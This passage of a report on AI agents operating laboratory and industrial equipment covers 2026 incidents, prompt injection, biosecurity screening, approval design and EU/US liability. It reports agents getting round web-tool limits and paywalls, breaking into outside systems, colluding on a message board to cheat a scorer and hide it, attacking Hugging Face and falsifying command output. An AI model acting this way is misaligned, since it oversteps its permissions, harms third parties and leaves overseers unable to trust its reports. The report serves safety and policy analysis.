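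Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them presumably assumed that nobody would invent evidence in a murder case, much as the engineer in the conveyor example took the restart button for granted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and considers the real-world impact minimal.

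Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. How often this happens is unclear. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. The company has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour.

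In a set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. This rate is a poor guide to how an agent told to run a plate reader would behave, because the model in these tests had been told to break into a network.

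Four earlier incidents are more directly relevant to laboratories. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

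Laboratories use simulators to test an agent's plans. An agent that treats its commands as simulated might reasonably try settings that it would avoid on a real machine, and a configuration error could send those settings to the machine. It is therefore safer to run the simulator on a computer with no connection to the equipment, whatever instructions the agent has.

### The attack on Hugging Face

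In the most serious incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

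*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent set up a message board on 8 July after deciding that its exercise had no legitimate solution. OpenAI had put the agents in separate, isolated environments, but about 1,200 of them used such a board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate so that the automatic scorer would not fail them for it.

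The attack grew out of that effort. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and later a way to extract files, and hundreds of others were using the method within hours. In all, about 700 agents took part. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

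In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent also tried to falsify records by deliberately making a command's output look different from what the command had produced. The investigators saw only obvious trials of this technique, and they found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, they saw about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and OpenAI has said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

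### What would change with equipment

Both incidents were digital, but an agent with access to equipment could overstep for the same reasons, such as a task it can't complete, a gap in its instructions or a score it is trying to raise. A persistent agent might get around a driver's limits by using the manufacturer's on-screen program, much as Claude used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web tool.

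Training agents to give up easily would make them much less useful. But an agent can persist at a task and still respect a restriction, as Claude did at QuEra when it waited for a person's approval. Developers need agents to do both, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that agents don't yet do so reliably.

The consequences would be harder to reverse. A police department can delete a false tip, even 81 days late, but a laboratory can't recover a sample that an agent used up. Some of the agents in the OpenAI incident ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the other agents. In software, that wastes a test run, but an agent that did the same with laboratory equipment could waste a patient's only tissue sample.

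The number of agents would matter less when they share equipment. A company can run 1,200 copies of an agent at once, but if they all shared one liquid handler, they could do only as much work as that machine allows. Each physical step also takes time, which gives people some chance to intervene. This protection weakens as a laboratory adds machines, and it doesn't help with an action that takes a second, such as opening a valve.

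Falsified transcripts are a problem for any laboratory that relies on an agent's own account. A record kept by the equipment, on a computer the agent can't write to, would still show what temperature the heater reached. Hardware interlocks would also keep working, since they don't depend on what the agent reports or intends.

The attack exposes another way to reach machines, through the software their owners install. Hugging Face distributes LeRobot, a robotics software library, and is adding MHS support to it. Anyone who altered such a library could affect every robot whose owner installed the new version. Greenblatt's summary doesn't suggest that the agents did this, but the investigation didn't cover the full extent of the break-in. Robot owners can reduce the risk by checking where an update came from and trying it first on a machine that isn't holding anything.

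### Why industrial controls are exposed

The computers that run physical processes, known as operational technology, often stay in service for decades. Many date from a time when people could reach them only by entering the building. Some widely used industrial protocols don't check who sent a command, so a controller carries out commands from any device that can reach it. Security updates may require stopping production, so owners put them off. Meanwhile, companies have connected plants to office networks to collect data and let suppliers do maintenance remotely.

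In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the controllers of its safety system, which shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous. They installed malicious software, known as Triton, that could have prevented such a shutdown. An error triggered a shutdown, and investigators found the intrusion. The attack injured nobody. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

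Skilled people built Triton, and the US government later linked it to a Russian state research institute. It shows that intruders can target a protective function that runs in software, whereas they can't alter a mechanical relief valve over a network.

An AI agent gives intruders a new way to reach equipment. If the agent has permission to operate a press, an intruder who takes over its account can operate the press too, without understanding the press's controller. Documents that help agents, such as MHS reference files, would also help intruders. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) similarly warns that collecting a plant's operating data in one place could help attackers plan more precise damage.

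An intruder may be able to direct an agent without the account, through prompt injection. The intruder hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can happen because language models receive both instructions and data as text and don't always distinguish between them. In a laboratory, the hidden instructions could be in supplier documents, file names or the notes in a device's driver. An ordinary control program doesn't have this weakness because it reads a temperature as a number and can't interpret a sentence as a command.

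Limiting an agent's permissions is more dependable than relying on it to detect every hidden instruction. An agent that only needs to read a microscope's images shouldn't have permission to move the stage. It is best to let only people change driver notes or limits, so that a misled agent can't loosen the rules for the next agent.

### Official guidance

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and eight other agencies wrote the guidance together, representing seven countries in all, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure and sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether a plant has a good reason to use it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The risks it lists include prompt injection and attackers manipulating a model into bypassing safety measures.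 Under the guidance, ordinary security measures such as access control, auditing and encryption still apply.

The guidance also says that small predictive models usually work close to the machines, for example by detecting unusual vibration. Language models typically work in the business layers at the top of the plant's systems, possibly on data exported from the control network. If data can only flow out of that network, someone who tricks the language model can make it give bad advice but can't use it to open a valve.

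MHS, by contrast, is designed to let a language model send commands to devices. That may be reasonable in a laboratory with small quantities and good interlocks, but in a water treatment plant it would remove a separation that limits the damage from intruders and mistaken agents. A plant could keep most of the benefit by letting an agent propose changes that an operator then enters.

An operator is a useful check on an AI system only if they can judge its commands independently. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. False alarms also distract them. After an intrusion, a plant may have to disconnect its agents immediately, and staff would then have to run it manually.

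### Customers with a dangerous purpose

A customer can send harmful commands without breaking into a system. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) treats cloud laboratories as a new kind of business that is hard to fit into export controls. Governments designed those controls largely for equipment, materials and technical knowledge that cross a border, but a cloud laboratory's customer may receive only data while the machine stays where it is.

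Biology and chemistry cause the most concern because a small quantity of some pathogens or poisons could harm many people. An early test suggested that a model's refusals were not enough. In 2023 the developers of the chemistry agent Coscientist asked it to make 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons agents, and it went ahead with planning four. Coscientist ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and AI companies have since added stronger safeguards. But a laboratory can't know which model wrote an order, or whether that model had any safeguards.

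Suppliers of synthetic DNA have the longest experience of screening. Software compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. The method works best for known dangers. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that checks on content are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

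It proposes a system modelled on the rules for banks, which have to verify their customers' identities and look for suspicious transactions. Research institutions would be responsible for vetting their own scientists and would vouch for them. Software would still screen sequences, and a third layer would detect behaviour that doesn't fit a customer's declared research.

Some arithmetic explains why customer checks help. Let *r* be the share of orders that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious orders that screening flags and *f* the share of innocent orders that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged order is malicious is

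*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and screening flags 95% of malicious orders and 1% of innocent ones. Then only about one in 10,500 flagged orders is malicious. A reviewer who sees thousands of false alarms will probably start approving flagged orders quickly. If institutions vouched for 95% of customers and the malicious order came from the other 5%, reviewers could concentrate on about 500 flagged orders per million instead of 10,000.

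Vouching can fail because some dangerous people have excellent credentials, so orders from vetted customers still need some review. For example, the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

### Screening a whole experiment

DNA screening covers only part of what a cloud laboratory does. Mathew points out in *OmnyraCloud* that an experiment can have a dangerous aim even if it uses no synthetic DNA and each step looks harmless. In Mathew's hackathon prototype, a language model reads the entire protocol in five stages and rates its risks. The prototype accepts common formats, including the programs that run Opentrons liquid handlers.

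The safety checks that laboratories already use don't assess whether an experiment should be run. A competently written order for a dangerous experiment could pass Google's VERID simulation, including the chemical compatibility rules that Delley and colleagues describe, because its steps would be physically sound.

| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | Genes from known pathogens and toxins | New sequences, experiments without synthetic DNA |
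| Customer | People without a legitimate reason for the work | Vetted people who misuse their access |
| Whole protocol | Harmless steps that add up to a dangerous aim | Little testing so far |
| Materials | Anything the laboratory doesn't keep in stock | Samples that customers send in |
| Behaviour over time | Orders that don't fit the declared research | Needs a history of orders |

The check on materials may be the most dependable, because no one has to work out a customer's intentions. A laboratory that keeps no dangerous organisms or weapons precursors can't use them, even if a customer gives a convincing reason for the order.

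### Where screening is voluntary or missing

Many large DNA suppliers screen orders under an agreement among themselves. Under a 2024 US federal framework, recipients of federal research money were to buy only from suppliers that screen. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Epstein, Webster and colleagues, 2024) recommended comprehensive screening policies for the industry. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the federal framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The British government's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

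A rule attached to research funding doesn't apply to a private buyer. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds the same gap in the wider US system, where oversight applies mainly to federally funded research.

If DNA suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders, they stop fewer than 80% of malicious customers, because those customers can look for a supplier that doesn't. Voluntary screening also puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage, since they pay for reviewers and sometimes lose sales. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage within one country, but DNA is easy to ship, so customers could still order from suppliers abroad that don't screen.

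Cloud laboratories have fewer established practices to draw on, but there are few of them to regulate. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that people concerned about biosecurity have exaggerated how many exist and risk losing allies as a result. It quotes the 2024 US framework, which defines a cloud laboratory as highly automated, capable of many kinds of analysis and synthesis, and operated remotely through software. A company with one robot that runs one test wouldn't qualify. If the number is small, governments could set requirements for nearly all of them without much bureaucracy.

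### Does AI help beginners do laboratory work?

How much screening matters depends partly on how many people could carry out a dangerous experiment without a professional laboratory. They would need more than written instructions. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that began at Los Alamos National Laboratory in July 2024, in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as growing and separating cells.

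Active Site, a US research organisation, ran a larger trial between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They attempted harmless tasks that resemble stages of work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

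Those numbers are too small to rule out an important effect. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with AI having no effect or making success less likely.

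AI helped far more with work done on a computer. In a study published in February 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave beginners biology problems to solve, some of which took many hours. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results.

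The difference between the studies suggests that hands-on skill was still a barrier in 2025. A model could tell beginners what to do, but they had to recognise contaminated cells and pipette accurately themselves. The models in the Active Site trial are well over a year old, and newer ones may give better advice, particularly if they can watch the work through a camera. The trial also didn't test what happens when a machine does the pipetting.

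### Skill barriers and central records

Remote laboratories could remove the barrier that stopped most of those beginners. Their robots already pipette well, and their staff maintain the equipment. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory also publishes its ordering interface for AI agents, so a customer might not need bench skills or the ability to write an order.

Defenders of remote laboratories reply that these laboratories bring experiments to a place where someone can check them. A customer has to open an account and pay, and the company can inspect the order before running it. Its systems can also keep much better records than a person at a bench. For each run, VERID stores the state of the equipment, video and a log that links every line of the protocol to the machine's commands, none of which investigators would have for an experiment in a garage.

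Robots may also help beginners less than the first argument assumes, since the AutoLabs agents did worse with non-experts' answers. A customer who doesn't understand the experiment would struggle to tell whether a disappointing result came from a bad plan or a bad sample.

The reply is persuasive for a company that reviews its orders, but if nobody reads the logs, even complete ones would help investigators only after the harm. Review also costs money, so a company competing on price has a reason to do less of it.

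Harmful commands are harder to catch on privately owned equipment, because no laboratory company would see the experiments that an agent ran on its user's own liquid handler. The AI company might see them, but MHS works with any model, including models that people download and run on their own computers. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was developing a physical safety roadmap and strengthening its policies and enforcement against misuse, but these measures can apply only to its own models.

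A liquid handler does only part of the work, however, and its owner still has to obtain the materials. DNA suppliers can therefore check some customers who never use a cloud laboratory, so gaps in DNA screening become more serious as private automation gets cheaper.

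## Who authorises an agent's actions and who is liable for harm

Screening customers does not stop a well-meaning laboratory or factory from giving an agent more freedom than it intended. Someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do without asking. If the agent then causes an injury, regulators, insurers and courts will want to know who made that decision.

### Four permissions

An agent may need more than permission to operate a device. It may also need permission to use up material, such as samples or steel, and to change the experiment or product, for example by testing a lower concentration. It may need permission to accept a result, which means deciding that a measurement or finished part is good enough for others to rely on.

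Limits in a driver mostly cover the first permission. elmerdata points out that an agent can keep a machine within its operating range and still exhaust a unique sample, alter a comparison group or spoil a planned analysis. In a factory, an agent permitted to run a press could stay within every force and speed limit and still scrap 500 good brackets or pass 500 bad ones.

### A new plate and a question

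The Carnegie Mellon agent used all four permissions. It measured a dilution series of a coloured dye, which stood in for a drug candidate, and fitted a curve to the readings. The usual measure of such a fit is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²

where *yᵢ* is a reading, *ŷᵢ* is the curve's value at that point and *ȳ* is the average reading. A perfect fit gives 1. On the first plate, with a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre, *R*² came out below 0.9. The agent rejected the curve, repeated the work on a fresh plate with a top concentration of 100 and accepted the second result. No human took part in any of these decisions.

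The agent did not exceed its authority, because the team had designed the workflow so that it would judge the curve and adjust the range. But elmerdata notes that the published account doesn't describe how the team set the limits of that authority, such as how many plates the agent could use or how large a change would have required a person to step in. This hardly matters with a cheap dye, but with a rare sample the number of permitted attempts could be the most important limit in the experiment.

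Zihao Song's agent at the University of Washington had much less discretion. It monitored a machine that copied DNA through repeated heating and cooling. When the curve of the rising signal matched a certain pattern, the agent asked the researcher whether to stop or continue. If told to stop, it ended the reaction and cooled the samples to 4°C.

Asking also takes time. Each cycle can nearly double the amount of DNA, so an answer three cycles late could leave almost eight times as much as intended. A laboratory that uses this arrangement therefore also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody answers.

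Anthropic writes only that the agent "halts the procedure at the right moment", which sounds as if the agent makes the decision. Both pilots used MHS, so the standard didn't determine who decided.

| Permission | Carnegie Mellon | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Operate the device | Agent | Agent, which stops the run only when told to |
| Use up material | Agent took a second plate | No fresh material involved in the decision |
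| Change the experiment | Agent halved the top concentration | Researcher chose when to stop |
| Accept the result | Agent | Researcher judged whether the reaction had gone far enough |

### Waiting for approval

Some of QuEra's experiments paused overnight because the agent often asked for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and nobody was there to answer. According to noze, QuEra's team told Anthropic that it preferred an overly cautious agent to one that wasn't cautious enough.

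Even rare unanswered requests can leave equipment idle for most of a night. If each of the 363 experiments in QuEra's 16-hour tuning run had a 1% chance of leading to a request that nobody answered, the run would have less than a 3% chance (0.99³⁶³) of finishing without a pause. On average, it would pause after a little more than four hours.

QuEra describes its staff as "reviewing every step", which is hard to reconcile with experiments that ran overnight with nobody in the building. Staff presumably reviewed many of the steps afterwards. Later review can still be valuable. One of the company's laser specialists more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. But later review can't prevent a harmful action the agent has already taken.

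Asking for approval more often weakens oversight, because people who receive dozens of harmless requests start approving them by reflex. Approval is useful only if the approver has the relevant evidence, enough time to consider it and the power to refuse. A tired researcher who approves a request at 3 a.m. provides little protection, even though the log will show that a human approved the action.

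One solution is to approve routine actions in advance and have people review only the rest. The trapped-ion control system described earlier automatically approves code that passes a simulation and stays within preset limits, and it refers sensitive actions to an operator. Each approval covers the exact contents of one command, so an agent can't get approval for one command and then send another.

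### An agent with approved limits

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published in November 2026, researchers in Toronto gave most of the approval before the run began. A researcher told the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, the requirements for finding the best oxidant. The agent then drafted limits covering the goal, the measure of success, the instrument's method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells it could sample. The researcher approved these limits once and turned on a separate switch that let the agent act.

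The agent could then choose which well to measure next, repeat a doubtful measurement and end the campaign without asking. It could not change the method, delete records or edit the history of its own actions. People had prepared the 28 mixtures by hand. The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

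The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, most of which needed no human decision. At 30 seconds each, approving all 465 would have taken a person nearly four hours. Software refused or deferred 12 of the calls. In one, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had turned on the switch. Most of the others were duplicates or requests for an instrument that was already busy. These cases show that the checks worked in ordinary use, but not that they would stop an agent that persistently looked for a way around them.

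People, however, did get around the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign's record. The agent used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

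The limit also didn't cover 11 single injections made before the campaign was approved or one blank injection during set-up. Including these, the instrument made 32 injections. This was harmless because there was plenty of sample, but a limit meant to protect scarce material would have to include test runs.

The researchers then replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different injection limits. When allowed eight or more injections, the agent always identified the best mixture, and it typically measured that mixture at about its seventh injection, versus an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best mixture only at the 21st. The researchers ran that case once, so the evidence is weak, but a generous limit may make an agent less selective as well as letting it use more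 material.

The team did not test the emergency stop during the physical campaign. Pressing it blocks new requests from the agent but lets the current injection finish and doesn't cut power to the machine. The software checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. People kept some control over whether to accept the result. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product, and the team made a pure sample of the compound to confirm the identification.

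### Records for an investigator

| Question after an accident | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Who allowed the agent to act? | The approval, the limits then in force and every later change |
| What information did the agent have? | Sensor readings, documents and instructions it received, with times |
| What did it command? | A log that the agent can't alter |
| What did the machine do? | Controller data, the state of each interlock, video |
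| Could someone have stopped it? | Alerts, replies and any withdrawal of access |
| Had anything changed? | Versions of the model, driver and safety software, and maintenance records |

The clocks on these systems have to be synchronised. If the clock on the agent's server is three seconds behind the one on the machine's controller, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a restart command came before or after someone opened a door. Rerunning the agent can't replace these records, because the agent might send a different command the second time.

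The Toronto system records each tool call, with its settings and result, under the name of the researcher who owns the project. The count of 12 refusals omits one that happened after the team exported the log. The researchers say they still need to create a single log that covers sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires certain AI-based safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for one year, and the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An injured person usually has three years to sue under the new Product Liability Directive, so a company that keeps records only for the minimum period could delete its best evidence before it is sued.

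### An accident at a milling machine

Suppose a European factory bought a milling machine in 2024. In February 2027 the factory pays an integrator, a firm that combines machines into a working system, to connect the machine and a new robot arm to an AI agent. In April a part jams. A worker opens the machine's door and reaches in without switching off the power. The agent treats the delay as a stalled job and sends a restart command. The arm crushes the worker's hand and drives the part into the spindle.

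A door switch should have prevented this, but the integrator had connected it only to the agent's software. Opening the door triggered a warning, which the agent did not act on. The employer had never trained staff to lock off the power before clearing a jam.

The accident falls in the middle of a change in European law:

| EU law | Applies from | Relevance to the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation from the makers of defective products, including software |
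| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safety of the newly combined system |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as managing workers | 2 December 2027, after amendment | None, because these rules start after the accident |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, after amendment | Not yet in force |

A correction moved the Machinery Regulation's starting date from 14 January to 20 January 2027. The 2024 milling machine remains under the older machinery and product-liability directives, while the system installed in February falls under the new rules. Countries implement the Product Liability Directive through their own laws, so details will differ between them.

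The AI Act would play a small part even after 2028. It sets duties for companies but gives an injured person no right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The Act's 2026 amendments also largely leave requirements for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation.

### The employer

A 1989 EU directive requires employers to assess risks and train their workers. The factory failed to do this for jams, and a national inspectorate could penalise it. Compensation depends on the country. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays the worker without proof of fault, and the worker generally can't sue the employer unless the employer caused the injury intentionally.

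American law is broadly similar. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but its rules on guarding machines and locking off their power would apply here. The maximum penalty for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025, which is small compared with the cost of a crushed hand. The factory would also have to report the accident within 24 hours if the worker was admitted to hospital.

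Workers' compensation in most US states covers an injured worker's medical care and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker usually gives up the right to sue the employer. A worker who wants damages for pain or the rest of their lost income therefore has to sue another company, such as the integrator, the equipment maker or the model developer.

The factory would have to rely on its insurance or its contract with the integrator to cover the damaged spindle, because the EU's product-liability rules compensate people and exclude property used only for business. US courts also tend to leave purely commercial losses to contracts, although damage to property other than the product itself can sometimes support a claim.

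### The integrator and the equipment maker

The integrator looks most exposed to liability in this example because it relied on software for a protective function that the software could ignore. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that combines machines to work as one unit generally counts as the manufacturer of that unit. It has to assess the risks of the whole installation, including unexpected restarts.

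A factory that itself connects an agent to a single existing machine could also become the legal manufacturer of the modified machine. A company takes on a manufacturer's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", which can be digital. This means a change that the original maker didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require, for example, new guards that alter the safety controls.

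The milling machine's maker has a good defence if the machine was safe when it left the factory and the integrator created the danger. The defence would be weaker if the maker had supplied a driver for AI agents, because it would have expected agents to send commands to the machine. It would also have had reason to warn customers that a remote restart must never depend on software alone. US courts ask similar questions about modifications, and in many states a maker can still be liable for a change it should have foreseen.

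The worker could recover different amounts under the two legal systems. Under the EU directive, each company liable for a defect owes the worker the full compensation, and the companies divide the cost among themselves. The employer's mistake doesn't reduce that amount, though the worker's own carelessness might. Some US states divide damages by fault and count the employer's share even though the worker can't sue the employer. If a jury in one of those states put the loss at $500,000 and assigned half the fault to the employer, the other companies would owe a total of $250,000.

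### The model developer

The developer's liability is the hardest to predict. The new EU directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet, so the developer can't avoid a claim by saying it sold a service. A developer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update it controls. But the worker still has to show that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. One wrong command from a general-purpose model may not be enough to show a defect, particularly if its developer warned customers not to use it for protective functions.

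The directive makes a defect and a causal link easier to prove in complicated cases. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, so it has a good reason to keep complete logs.

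In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. If a court doesn't treat the model as a product, an injured worker can still claim negligence but must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

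Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Foreseeability is also central to California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has accepted that argument yet, and the case doesn't involve a physical injury. But an injured worker's lawyer could similarly argue that a developer whose models had worked around restrictions in tests should have expected them to ignore a machine's warning.

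A developer's published warnings could help either side in a liability dispute. If a machine controlled by an AI model injured a worker, the developer could cite a statement like Anthropic's, that Claude's physical reasoning needs expert oversight, to show that it had warned the integrator. The worker could cite the same statement to show that the developer knew about the danger when it offered the model for use with machines.
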